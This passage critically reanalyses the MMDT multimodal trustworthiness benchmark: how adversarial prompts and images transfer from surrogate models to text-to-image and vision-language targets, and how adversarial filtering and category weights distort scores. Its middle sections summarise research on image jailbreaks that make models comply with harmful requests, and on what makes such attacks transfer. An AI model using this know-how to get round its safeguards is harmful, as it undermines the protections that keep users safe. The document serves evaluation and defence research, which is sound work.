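Xu and colleagues publish a control for 15 of MMDT's 18 models, all but Amazon's three Nova models. For those 15, the table gives overall accuracy (%) and the relative loss calculated from it.

| Model | Plain inputs | Altered inputs | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text-to-image** | | | |
| DALL·E 2 | 61.34 | 46.66 | 23.9 |
| DALL·E 3 | 80.76 | 61.38 | 24.0 |
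| Dreamlike | 63.33 | 48.70 | 23.1 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 66.08 | 46.80 | 29.2 |
| Openjourney | 63.14 | 46.22 | 26.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 70.59 | 54.00 | 23.5 |
| Flux | 77.02 | 61.60 | 20.0 |
| **Vision-language** | | | |
| GPT-4V | 87.11 | 85.27 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.89 | 90.04 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA | 89.32 | 70.02 | 21.6 |
| InternVL2 | 83.68 | 84.91 | −1.5 |
| Mini-InternVL | 85.73 | 85.11 | 0.7 |
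| CogVLM | 84.39 | 86.50 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.99 | 83.37 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 85.16 | 84.39 | 0.9 |

Every text-to-image model lost between 14 and 20 points. DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 both lost 24% of their correct responses when the prompts were altered. Xu and colleagues describe DALL·E 3 as more robust, but it was more accurate on the altered prompts only because it was more accurate on the original ones.

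Shared encoders can't fully explain these losses. DeepFloyd-IF lost more than Openjourney, even though it encodes prompts with T5, a text model unrelated to CLIP, while Openjourney is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion and therefore closely related to the surrogates.

The breakdown by task suggests another cause. Accuracy on attributes fell by 28 to 40 points, compared with 4 to 15 for objects and 4 to 14 for spatial relations. Suppose the prompt asks for a black bus, the attacker wants a red one, and the optimised suffix contains a word related to red. A bus can't easily be both entirely black and entirely red, so a model that follows the suffix will fail whatever its encoder. Objects conflict less, because a picture can easily include both a cup and a bird. Reading the suffixes and removing those that name or suggest the target colour would show how much of the transfer comes from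 this conflict. Random suffixes of the same length would be a useful control here too.

The images had far less effect. GPT-4o lost 1.85 points, or 36 of the 1,948 images, and InternVL2 and CogVLM did slightly better on the altered images than on the plain ones. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that vision-language models "are still vulnerable to adversarial input images", citing LLaVA's 70.02%.

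LLaVA is the exception because one of the three surrogates was closely related to it. The ranked version uses the language model Vicuna and the surrogate uses Mistral, but both build on CLIP's image encoder, which the attack targets. LLaVA scored 38.30% overall and 26.12% for objects on images made with the related surrogate, compared with about 87.8% overall on images made with the other two. Its accuracy on plain images, weighted for the same mix of tasks, would be about 88.5%, so almost all of its loss comes from the related surrogate's images.

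For the other models, the set mostly measures how well they recognise objects, attributes and positions in artificial pictures. GPT-4o's score of 90.04% is not evidence that it would resist an attack, because nobody optimised these images against GPT-4o or a model known to be related to it. A developer who included a surrogate related to GPT-4o might get a very different ranking.

CogVLM answered 73.85% of the spatial questions correctly on Qwen-VL's images and 8.59% on InstructBLIP's, while GPT-4o scored 36.92% and 60.10%. Transfer is unlikely to explain such large differences in opposite directions. The correct positions may be distributed differently in the two groups of images. A model that favours one answer would then score higher on one group than on the other.

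### Which surrogate and which algorithm transfer best?

Xu and colleagues claim that the prompts they optimised with OpenDalle as the surrogate transfer best. DALL·E 2 scored 36.34% on these prompts and 57.41% on those optimised with Stable Diffusion v1.5. However, the two sets contain very different proportions of the three tasks, and spatial prompts are much harder than the others even without an attack.

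The overall score counts every prompt equally:

$$A = \frac{n_o a_o + n_a a_a + n_s a_s}{n_o + n_a + n_s}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy on each task and $n$ the number of prompts, with subscripts for objects, attributes and spatial relations. Xu and colleagues' results don't give the numbers of prompts by surrogate, but it is possible to infer them from the percentages. OpenDalle seems to have supplied 205 object prompts, 133 attribute prompts and 914 spatial prompts. For DALL·E 2, this gives

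$$\frac{205 \times 80.98 + 133 \times 51.88 + 914 \times 24.07}{1252} \approx 36.34$$

which matches the published score. For Stable Diffusion v1.5, the inferred numbers are 216, 202 and 115, which also reproduce the published 57.41%.

The following table shows DALL·E 2's overall accuracy (%), recalculated from Xu and colleagues' scores by task and surrogate, with each task weighted one third.

| Surrogate | Object | Attribute | Spatial | Spatial share of prompts | Published overall | Equal weights |
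|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDalle | 80.98 | 51.88 | 24.07 | 73% | 36.34 | 52.31 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 79.17 | 52.48 | 25.22 | 22% | 57.41 | 52.29 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | 71.92 | 58.16 | 31.67 | 31% | 53.43 | 53.92 |

The gap of 21 points between the first two surrogates disappears. OpenDalle's prompts look more damaging because nearly three quarters of them are spatial.

This imbalance came from the number of prompts attacked, not from the attack itself. Spatial success rates were similar on OpenDalle and Stable Diffusion v1.5, but the percentages imply about 572 pairs of prompts for OpenDalle and only 72 for Stable Diffusion v1.5. Xu and colleagues attacked only pairs that the surrogate could already draw. OpenDalle, the better surrogate, could probably draw more of them, so it supplied more of the hardest kind of prompt.

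Differences in prompt type also confound the comparison between the two algorithms, GCG and MMP. Every target model scores lower overall on MMP's prompts than on GCG's, so Xu and colleagues conclude that MMP's prompts transfer better. But about 57% of MMP's prompts are spatial, compared with 41% of GCG's.

The next table applies equal weights to both comparisons for all seven targets. Each entry is a gap in percentage points. A positive number supports the published conclusion, either that OpenDalle's prompts transfer better than Stable Diffusion v1.5's or that MMP's transfer better than GCG's.

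| Target | OpenDalle's lead, published | With equal weights | MMP's lead, published | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| DALL·E 3 | 5.8 | −5.5 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| Dreamlike | 26.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | −3.9 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 27.1 | 1.5 | 7.9 | −1.3 |
| Openjourney | 25.0 | 3.0 | 5.3 | −3.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 18.8 | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| Flux | 17.9 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 0.9 |
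| Average | 20.2 | 0.7 | 6.4 | −0.5 |

Neither conclusion holds as a general rule. With the inferred numbers of prompts, the margin of error on an equally weighted gap between the two surrogates is about five points, so most of the remaining differences could be due to chance. The results still follow a pattern by task. Every target did worse on MMP's spatial prompts than on GCG's, and all except DALL·E 3 did worse on GCG's object prompts than on MMP's.

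Someone who wants to produce many difficult prompts also needs to count the attempts that failed on the surrogate. Each algorithm seems to have had 600 attempts at objects, from which GCG produced 449 prompts and MMP 232. DALL·E 3 failed on about 15% of each group. GCG therefore yielded roughly 11 failures on DALL·E 3 per 100 attempts and MMP six, although some of these would have occurred without any suffix. (The two algorithms' successes account for all 681 object prompts in MMDT, so the set apparently contains no typo prompts.)

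Weighting also distorts two results for vision-language models. Xu and colleagues report that InstructBLIP's images transfer best to GPT-4V, but with equal weights GPT-4V scores 77.2% on those images and 74.2% on LLaVA's, which means LLaVA's transfer better. In the overall ranking, Nova Lite and Nova Pro average roughly 79%, ahead of only LLaVA. Their averages weight the tasks equally, whereas the other models' averages weight every image equally. Calculated like the rest, the Nova models score 87.9% and 87.2%, which places them second and third, behind GPT-4o.

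### Failures to transfer between vision-language models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for transfer on a much larger scale in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Working with more than 40 open models, they optimised images to make models comply with harmful requests, and another language model scored how harmful and useful the answers were. The images always worked on the models they were optimised against but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same image encoder or language model.

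Attacking several models at once is a common way to improve transfer, since an image that works on all of them might exploit a weakness that other models share. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it.

One study found partial transfer only between nearly identical models. When the target models had the same starting weights as the attacked model but some additional training data, their scores rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model. Further training also weakened the effect. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data raised the model's score after three passes only from about 30% to about 40%. Attacking eight closely related models together produced strong transfer to most of the related models held out of the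 attack.

The exception was a model with the same starting parts whose projection was first trained separately. Even the group of eight failed against it, which suggests that how a model passes image information to its language model strongly affects whether failures carry over.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may give the search too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible forms, while a 512-by-512-pixel colour picture has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. With so many candidates, a search can find an image that works on eight models without finding a weakness they share with a ninth. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, which fits this explanation.

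The attacks had different aims, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with LLaVA's large loss in MMDT. MMDT's method changes the image encoder's output, so it also affects other models with similar encoders. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised the final answer through the whole model, so a different language model or projection could undo the effect. They don't claim that transfer is impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks.

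The first kind of attack may require a shared encoder, but encoders vary a lot. In tests on 1,000 COCO photographs, *VEAttack* (2025) found that images made with the encoders of Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2 rarely disrupted other models' captions. One reason, according to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), is that encoders give weight to different regions of the same picture, so changing a region that matters to one may hardly affect another. The paper also found that LLaVA, when writing an answer, relied on different regions from those its encoder emphasised.

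### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose a reason why text attacks transfer but these image attacks do not. Models trained on similar data give similar outputs for the same input, but their internal representations can differ considerably. An attack can therefore transfer if it changes the input, but usually not if it changes a representation.

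In their simplest example, two networks always give the same output. The first computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its representation of the input and $w$ is a list of weights. The second uses $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ as its representation and $Q^{\top}w$ as its weights, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$ cancel, so changing $x$ affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds the same $\delta$ to each representation, the first output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$.

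For example, suppose the first network has the representation (3, 1) and the weights (2, 0), so its output is 6. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, the second network has the representation (1, −3) and the weights (0, −2), and its output is also 6. Adding (−2, 0) to each representation lowers the first output to 2 but leaves the second at 6.

When $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second network, relative to the first, is about

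$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%, and the effect has the wrong sign half the time. This is an extreme case, because real models aren't random rotations of one another, especially if they share an encoder.

Gupta and colleagues then tested the idea on trained models. With ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, changes to the pixels transferred, but changes to the internal layers mostly did not. They also optimised text suffixes against two of 16 vision-language models at a time and tested the suffixes on the other 14, without giving any model an image. Over three repetitions, success rates on the held-out models ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the language model came from the same family. The image encoder made little difference, as expected in a test without images.

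This explanation treats images as representations, which is debatable. A photograph is an input in the ordinary sense, and attacks on pixels do transfer between image classifiers. Gupta and colleagues argue that only text is an input to the language model inside a vision-language model, while the converted image vectors act like a direct disturbance of its internal state. They also found that image attacks can transfer when two models' converted image vectors are closely aligned, which would account for LLaVA's trouble with a related model's images. To predict transfer, a benchmark maker would have to measure that alignment before running the attack.

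### Later claims of better transfer

Several studies since 2025 report much higher rates on closed models:

- *JailBound* (2025) gives success rates of 75.24% on GPT-4o, 70.06% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 56.55% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports 36% to 57% on Gemini with images made on three open models, compared with 1% to 5% for a simpler attack.
- *VERA-V* (2025) made test cases on GPT-4o-mini and reports 62% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 66% on InternVL3-8B and 43% on GPT-4o.

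These figures don't refute Schaeffer and colleagues, whose result covers only optimised images and uses a different measure of success. *VERA-V*'s cases include prompts, and text may carry over for the reasons Gupta and colleagues give. *Defense-to-Attack*'s rates barely vary with the surrogate (45%, 50% and 45% on one set of requests), so it would be useful to know how often the same requests succeed with an unoptimised picture. In *VERA-V*, the lowest rate was on GPT-4o, presumably the target most closely related to the model used to make the cases. The rates may therefore reflect how easily each target complies more than how well failures transfer.

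More recent papers continue to claim progress. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) reports higher success than earlier methods on both open and closed models. *FORCE* (2025) also aims to improve transfer but reports that its images still fall short against commercial models. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) claims high success on privately fine-tuned versions of an open model. That result is easier to reconcile with Schaeffer and colleagues' findings, because a surrogate's fine-tuned copies are among the models most similar to it.

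## Selecting the hardest items and what that does to the scores

Xu and colleagues also used surrogate models to choose unoptimised items, including plain questions about ordinary photographs. They prepared far more items than they needed, tested them on three open models and kept those that the models got wrong. This method, called adversarial filtering, saves effort because an item that every model gets right doesn't help compare them, but it makes the scores hard to interpret.

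### How MMDT's filter works

For the plain photographs in the hallucination task, the procedure has four steps:

1. Write 2,000 questions about COCO photographs for each of five tasks: objects, counting, attributes, positions and actions.
2. Put the questions to three surrogates: LLaVA (the Mistral version), Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP.
3. Keep 100 questions per task that all three get wrong.
4. Have people check each kept question and its answer key.

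The surrogates averaged 51.4%, 51.4% and 43.6% on the full pool. On the 500 kept questions, they all scored zero, which the selection rule guarantees. The ten target models scored between 16.1% (LLaVA) and 28.5% (Nova Pro), with GPT-4o at 25.3%.

Those scores cover only part of the pool, and for some tasks a small part. Qwen-VL got 20.8% of the object questions wrong, so all three surrogates got at most that share wrong together. GPT-4o's 14% on objects applies only to the questions that all three missed.

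The out-of-distribution task provides some indirect evidence about the other questions. For this task, Xu and colleagues used the same pool but kept questions that surrogates answered correctly for the original photograph and incorrectly for a blurred or repainted version. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy (%) on original photographs only.

| Task | Questions that all three surrogates failed | Questions kept for the blur and noise tests | Questions kept for the artistic styles |
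|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 14.0 | 80.0 | 75.8 |
| Attributes | 8.0 | 64.2 | 61.7 |
| Positions | 32.0 | 61.7 | 59.2 |
| Counting | 52.7 | 44.2 | 45.2 |

GPT-4o looks almost blind to objects under one rule and fairly competent under the other. If it got 80% of all the remaining object questions right, its accuracy on the whole pool would be between 66% and 77%, depending on how many questions all three surrogates failed. That is a rough guess, since the 80% also comes from selected questions. (Counting goes the other way, probably because the hallucination task gives partial credit for each kind of object and the other task seems not to.)

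### What the 50% headline measures

Xu and colleagues report that every model averages below 50% on the hallucination task. In the introduction, they present this as evidence of "prevalent hallucination issues", but their later interpretation, that it shows how challenging the data are, is easier to defend.

The strength of the selection varies widely across the task's six parts. These are the results for vision-language models (%), averaged over the three surrogates.

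| Part | Share of candidates kept | Surrogates, all candidates | Surrogates, kept items | GPT-4o, kept items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain photographs | 5 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 25.3 |
| Distracting red boxes | 5 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 57.8 |
| Counterfactual questions | 6 | 35.3 | 5.5 | 50.7 |
| Co-occurring objects | 80 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| Misleading questions | 40 | 25.9 | 7.1 | 43.2 |
| Lettering | 42 | 34.0 | 13.1 | 36.8 |
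| Average | | 41.3 | 19.1 | 44.6 |

Selection cut the surrogates' average by more than half, but that average was already below 50% before selection. Some of the tasks are hard for these models. On the plain photographs, for example, they counted three kinds of object correctly 5% to 12% of the time. The text-to-image half is similar. Surrogates averaged 34% to 42% there before selection and 13% to 18% after it. A team could move the average above or below 50% by changing the mix of tasks.

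The effect of the selection on the target models' scores is unknown, because Xu and colleagues publish unfiltered hallucination scores only for the surrogates. GPT-4o's average on the kept items is already higher than the surrogates' average on all candidates. GPT-4o's own average on all candidates could easily be above 50%, in which case the headline claim would be false for that model on the full set.

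The rows of the table aren't comparable either. GPT-4o scored 25.3% on plain photographs and 57.8% on photographs with distracting red boxes, and the other nine vision-language models also did much better with the boxes. The boxes can't have helped them that much. The selection rule for plain photographs required surrogates to fail, while the rule for red boxes favoured questions that surrogates got right without the boxes and wrong with them, so the red-box questions were easier to begin with. This difference in selection largely explains the higher scores, which Xu and colleagues interpret as evidence that red boxes cause milder hallucination than the other parts of the task.

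The red-box items also don't fit their general description of the filter as keeping items on which the surrogates "mutually hallucinate". The surrogates answered 38.7% of these items correctly. The boxes had lowered average accuracy by less than two points, so there were probably too few shared failures to fill the set.

### Two equally good models with different scores

Filtering can also change which model looks better. Suppose a surrogate gets 40 of 100 items wrong, and the benchmark keeps only those 40. Models A and B each get 30 of the original 100 wrong, but the benchmark keeps 24 of the items A got wrong and 12 of the items B got wrong. A's error rate is therefore 60% on the benchmark and B's is 30%, although both were 30% on the full set.

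| | Errors on the 40 kept items | Errors on the 60 discarded items | Score on the kept items | Score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 | 6 | 40% | 70% |
| Model B | 12 | 18 | 70% | 70% |

The two models are equally good, but the filtered benchmark puts B 30 points ahead. The size of the distortion depends on how much a target's errors overlap with the surrogate's:

$$P(T \mid S) = P(T) \times L, \qquad L = \frac{P(T \text{ and } S)}{P(T)\,P(S)}$$

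where $T$ means that the target fails an item and $S$ that the surrogate does. For A, $L$ is 0.24 / (0.30 × 0.40) = 2, so its failure rate doubles from 30% to 60%. For B, $L$ is 1, because its errors are unrelated to the surrogate's, and the filtered score happens to be accurate.

In MMDT, LLaVA has the lowest score on plain inputs (16.1%), and Openjourney has the lowest among the text-to-image models (16.5%). Each is closely related to a surrogate. They may have a high $L$, or they may just be weaker than the other models, and only unfiltered scores could distinguish between these explanations.

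#### Faulty items survive the filter

The surrogates' error rates on the object questions were 22.1%, 20.8% and 24.1%. If their errors were unrelated, all three would have failed on only about 22 of the 2,000 questions. All three failed on at least 100, so their errors overlap a lot. Some of those questions must be hard for any model. Others may exploit associations that the three surrogates share, and some may have the wrong answer in the key.

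Wrong answer keys are a particular danger because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 2% of the keys in a pool of 2,000 questions are wrong, which is a respectable error rate for annotated data. If the surrogates answer all 40 of those questions correctly, all 40 pass the filter and could make up 40% of the 100 questions kept.

The human check in the last step is meant to catch these, but it has to catch nearly all of them, and Xu and colleagues don't say how many items it removed. Selecting the hardest items tends to keep questions like the snowboard one, whose accepted answer is "happy". In the plain set, the target models score lowest on attribute questions like that one, between 4% and 15%, although the surrogates got about 60% of them right before selection. Reading the 100 questions would show how much of this is due to model errors rather than flawed questions.

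### When a change with no effect looks disastrous

Keeping only the items that a model got right before some change and wrong after it creates a different problem. Suppose a text-to-image model has a 60% chance of drawing each of 1,000 prompts correctly, and rewording the prompts doesn't change that chance. It draws about 600 of the original prompts correctly, then gets about 40% of those, or 240, wrong by chance when they are reworded.

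On those 240 prompts, the model's accuracy is 100% with the original wording and 0% with the new one. Another 240 or so prompts went from wrong to right, but the rule discards them. If the model generated new images for the kept prompts, it would get about 60% right with either wording.

Xu and colleagues used this kind of rule for the prompts rewritten in Shakespearean English or with rare words. They started with 500 prompts per task and kept 100 for each style. For general helpfulness, which has no right or wrong answers, they kept the prompts with the largest drop in CLIP similarity. The surrogates seem to have generated one image for each version of a prompt, because 26 of their 27 published accuracies correspond to whole numbers out of 500. With only one image per version, it is impossible to tell whether a failure was due to the rewrite or to chance.

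The rule also can't have required every surrogate to succeed, although Xu and colleagues say they made sure that the surrogates performed correctly on the original versions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew only 52 of the 500 original spatial prompts correctly, which is too few to fill a set of 100, so many of the kept prompts must be ones that only one or two of the surrogates got right.

The target models' losses can still be real, because the targets generated new images for both versions and the surrogate's chance failures don't carry over to them. In the example, a second model with the same 60% chance would score about 60% on both versions of the 240 prompts. If a target scores lower on the reworded versions by more than chance would explain, the rewording lowered its performance on some of the prompts. But the loss is a poor estimate of the typical effect, because the filter tends to keep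 the prompts where rewording matters most, including faulty rewrites that no longer describe the original scene.

### Out-of-distribution losses before and after filtering

Before filtering, the three text-to-image surrogates lost between 4 and 16 points when the prompts changed style. On the filtered prompts, the seven target models with published results lost between 7 and 25 points. Stable Diffusion XL lost the most, falling from 54.14% to 29.13% with Shakespearean prompts.

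The difference between the full and filtered sets is clearest for colours and sizes in prompts with rare phrasing. On the full set, rare phrasing barely affected OpenDalle and Kandinsky, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 lost 10.5 points. After filtering, every target model lost at least 10 points, and the average loss was 21. Stable Diffusion XL fell from 47% to 14%. Xu and colleagues conclude that attributes are among the tasks most affected by changes of style, but the unfiltered results for rare phrasing hardly support that.

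These comparisons are only suggestive because the models before and after filtering are different. Stable Diffusion XL may be unusually sensitive to style. Its score could also fall further, since it started at 54%, compared with 35% for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The vision-language results allow a closer comparison because one surrogate and one target are both versions of LLaVA. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each lost.

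| Change to the photograph | LLaVA (Mistral), before filtering | LLaVA (Vicuna), after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 5.5 | 14.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| Pixelation | 2.9 | 10.6 |
| Van Gogh | 3.9 | 19.0 |
| Oil painting | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Watercolour | 0.2 | 6.5 |
| Average | 2.7 | 10.2 |

The loss is larger after filtering in all six rows and nearly four times as large on average. The individual rows are uncertain because the two versions have different language models and each figure in the last column rests on only about 160 questions. Still, the language model alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. The loss a product will suffer from ordinary blur is probably closer to the first column.

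### The dispute over adversarial filtering

Researchers in language processing argued about selecting the hardest items before MMDT existed. The best-known filtering algorithm, AFLite, comes from *WinoGrande* (2019), a large collection of language puzzles. It was designed to remove items that a model can solve by a shortcut, just as a model can answer a question about a banana's colour without seeing the picture.

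AFLite represents each item by an embedding. In each round, it trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the items and has them predict the answers to the others. An item's predictability is the share of those predictions that are correct:

$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for item } i}{\text{all predictions for item } i}$$

If 18 of 20 classifiers get an item right, its predictability is 0.9, so AFLite would remove it at a threshold of 0.75. Filtering continues in rounds until few removable items are left. *WinoGrande* used 6,000 of its 53,000 items to prepare the model that produced the embeddings, then discarded those items and filtered the remaining 47,000.

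*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) defends AFLite because it can remove shortcuts nobody has identified, whereas earlier methods dealt only with biases that researchers already knew about. This advantage only partly supports MMDT's filter. AFLite uses simple classifiers because their success suggests that an item is too predictable. MMDT's surrogates are complete vision-language models, and when one of them correctly answers that a surfboard is leaning on a wheelbarrow, the answer may well be based on the image, in which case discarding the question removes a valid test of vision.

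*Dynabench* (2021) makes a different case for difficult items. Models once took decades to match human scores on a benchmark, but by 2021 they often did so within a few years. People use the open Dynabench platform to write items against the best current models over several rounds, much as the AdVQA workers did with their questions. The paper predicted that this would speed up progress, because each round concentrates on what current models still get wrong.

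In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) reject the trend toward adversarial test sets, arguing that these sets guarantee low scores for current models while obscuring the abilities a benchmark should measure. They argue that adversarial collection doesn't fix the underlying faults in benchmarks, which need sounder design, more reliable annotation, larger size and more attention to social bias.

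#### An experiment with 18 models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence on the question in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They adapted AFLite to filter only the test items. For each of four collections of questions, they used 18 language models in turn as the adversary, the model whose embeddings guide the filter, and scored all 18 models on each filtered set.

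Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, and stronger adversaries generally made them harder still. On one collection, where each item had three possible answers, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

The rankings changed with the adversary, partly because the scores were so close that a few items could move a model several places. A model also nearly always fell in the ranking, and never rose, when the adversary was built on the same base model, as with model A in the worked example.

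Two of the collections had labels from five annotators per item, so Phang and colleagues could check how well people agreed. Annotators agreed less on the items that remained after filtering with stronger adversaries, while agreement stayed high on the items that AFLite removed in the first round. The filtered benchmark therefore ranks models mostly on questions that people dispute. Phang and colleagues note that these items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but could still be useful if the scoring allowed for disagreement, for example by asking a model to predict how people's answers are divided.

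Their results undermine the use of a collection of current failures to decide how good a model is, or which of two models is better. They don't reject adversarial benchmarks altogether, and *Dynabench*'s main argument still holds, since such a collection is a sensible place to look for improvements. The experiment used text models from 2021 and earlier, but MMDT's scores are similarly close together. On the plain photographs, six of the ten vision-language models scored between 21.7% and 25.3%, with a margin of error of about four points either way.

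A more optimistic argument about rankings builds on *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which treats a model's score on a subset of tasks as a stretched and shifted version of its full score, plus a remainder specific to that model. If the remainders are small, the subset gives the wrong scores but the right order. Adversarial filtering can make them large, because the remainders then depend on how closely each model resembles the surrogates. The paper also notes that tasks nearly every system fails contribute little to the ranking. A filter that keeps only shared failures will select many of these tasks.

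### Reducing the bias

#### Use surrogates that differ

Phang and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of adversary, or weighting the results from different filtered sets. Suppose a second surrogate in the earlier example also fails on 40 items but shares 24 errors with B and 12 with A. On those 40 items, A scores 70% and B scores 40%. Averaging the results from the two sets gives both models 55%, which restores the tie but is still well below their true 70%.

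A benchmark maker can test whether the selection penalises models related to the surrogates by selecting items with two of the three surrogates and scoring the third as if it were a target. If the third does much worse than unrelated models that matched it on the full pool, the selection has this bias. Using varied surrogates costs more and, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't solve the problem of disputed items. Requiring every surrogate to fail may even make that problem worse, since surrogates that answer correctly are marked wrong when the answer key is wrong.

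#### Run the selected items again

The run that selects an item shouldn't also count towards its score. After choosing the prompts, the maker can have the surrogates draw, say, five new pictures of each version and keep a prompt only if the difference persists. In the example with 240 prompts, the new pictures would show 60% accuracy for both wordings, so the apparent gap would disappear. The final scores then need another fresh run, because some prompts could also have passed the second selection by chance.

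*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the same principle to leaderboards, where the top model usually owes its rank partly to luck. It ranks models on a random half of the tasks and scores them on the other half, with 200 random splits per benchmark. If a vision-language model always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating that input adds no information, so the test maker needs a reworded question or another photograph of the same kind.

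#### Keep an unfiltered control set

The simplest remedy is to test every target on a random sample from the original pool as well. For the plain photographs in MMDT, adding 100 random questions per task would have doubled the number of questions and given each model's overall accuracy a margin of error of about four points. Readers could then compare GPT-4o's 25.3% with its score on typical questions. For altered items, the random sample should include both the original and altered versions, so that it also measures the average effect of the change.

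People should check the answer keys in both the random set and the filtered set, preferably without knowing which set an item came from. If they reject 2% of the random items and 30% of the filtered ones, the maker learns how many of the apparent failures were faulty questions.

#### Weight the items by their chance of selection

A benchmark can also mix hard and easy items and correct for the mixture. Let $N$ be the size of the pool, $\pi_i$ the probability that item $i$ enters the benchmark and $c_i$ equal to 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not. The estimated accuracy on the whole pool is

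$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{c_i}{\pi_i}$$

where the sum runs over the items in the benchmark. In the first example, suppose the maker keeps all 40 items that the surrogate failed and a random half of the other 60. The first group has $\pi_i = 1$ and the second $\pi_i = 0.5$, so each easy item counts twice. Model A gets 16 of the hard items right and, on average, 27 of the 30 easy ones, which gives (16 + 2 × 27) / 100, or 70%. Model B gets 28 and 21, which also gives 70%.

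This works only if every item in the pool had some chance of selection. A strict filter excludes the items that surrogates answered correctly, so no weighting can recover a target's overall accuracy from MMDT's published scores on plain photographs. The sample of easy items also has to be reasonably large. If the maker kept only six of the 60, each would count ten times, and a single wrong answer would lower a model's estimated accuracy by ten points.

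## From a set of attacks to a maintained benchmark

The weights at the end of the last section correct for how a team selected its items. A benchmark also needs weights for its categories, such as privacy and violence. These depend on how much each kind of failure matters, which no statistical formula can determine. Teams often set them without noticing when they decide how many items to write for each category.

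### Choosing the categories

A risk taxonomy lists the harms or skills that a benchmark is meant to test. For MMDT's safety task, Xu and colleagues built theirs from companies' usage policies, the categories of a commercial moderation service and earlier safety benchmarks. Combining these sources makes the list less likely to omit a serious harm, but it also turns company rules into test criteria. Gambling and alcohol are among the categories where models did worst. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers may have neglected gambling during safety training. A developer may also allow pictures of card games or of people drinking wine, in which case a model that draws them hasn't failed by its developer's standards.

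The paper's introduction gives 30 categories in this taxonomy for text-to-image models and 11 for vision-language models, but its section on safety gives 36 and 13. The second pair fits the item counts better, because each vision-language set has 390 items, which is 30 for each of 13 categories but doesn't divide evenly by 11.

MMDT's text-to-image part has ten requests per category in each version, so every harm gets the same weight. But ten requests are too few to measure any one harm precisely. If three of the ten lead to harmful pictures, the 95% margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way. Reducing it to ten points would take about 81 requests per category, or some 2,900 for all 36 categories in each version. A team with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between rough estimates for many harms and precise estimates for a few.

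### How weights can reverse a ranking

An overall score is a weighted average of the category scores:

$$S = \sum_c w_c\, a_c$$

where $a_c$ is the accuracy in category $c$ and the weights $w_c$ add up to 1. If every item counts equally, a category's weight is its share of the items. Suppose a benchmark has 80 questions about counting and 20 about lettering.

| | Counting | Lettering | Every item counts equally | Both categories count equally |
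|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 62% | 50% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Model A scores two points higher than Model B under one rule and ten points lower under the other. A is the better choice for counting stock on shelves, but B is probably better if the model also needs to read the labels.

The same thing happens in MMDT's hallucination task. Flux has the highest average of the text-to-image models in the results table, 39.7% against 38.7% for DALL·E 3, although the introduction names DALL·E 3 as the best. Flux owes its lead to lettering, where it scored 60.4% and DALL·E 3 scored 21.2%. On the other five parts, DALL·E 3 averages 42.2% and Flux 35.5%. Lettering makes up one sixth of the published average. If it made up one seventh, DALL·E 3 would lead by 39.2% to 39.1%. (Flux's doubtful score on misleading prompts affects this too. With the 41.6% from the detailed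 results, Flux would lead by about four points overall but would still trail without lettering.)

RTVLM, the fixed set of cases that TRUST-VLM used for comparison, weights its categories less visibly. *Red Teaming Visual Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides RTVLM's 5,200 items into faithfulness (1,800), privacy (400), safety (1,000) and fairness (2,000). Fairness has five times as many items as privacy, but the two have the same weight in the overall score because it averages ten columns of results, four each for faithfulness and safety and one each for privacy and fairness.

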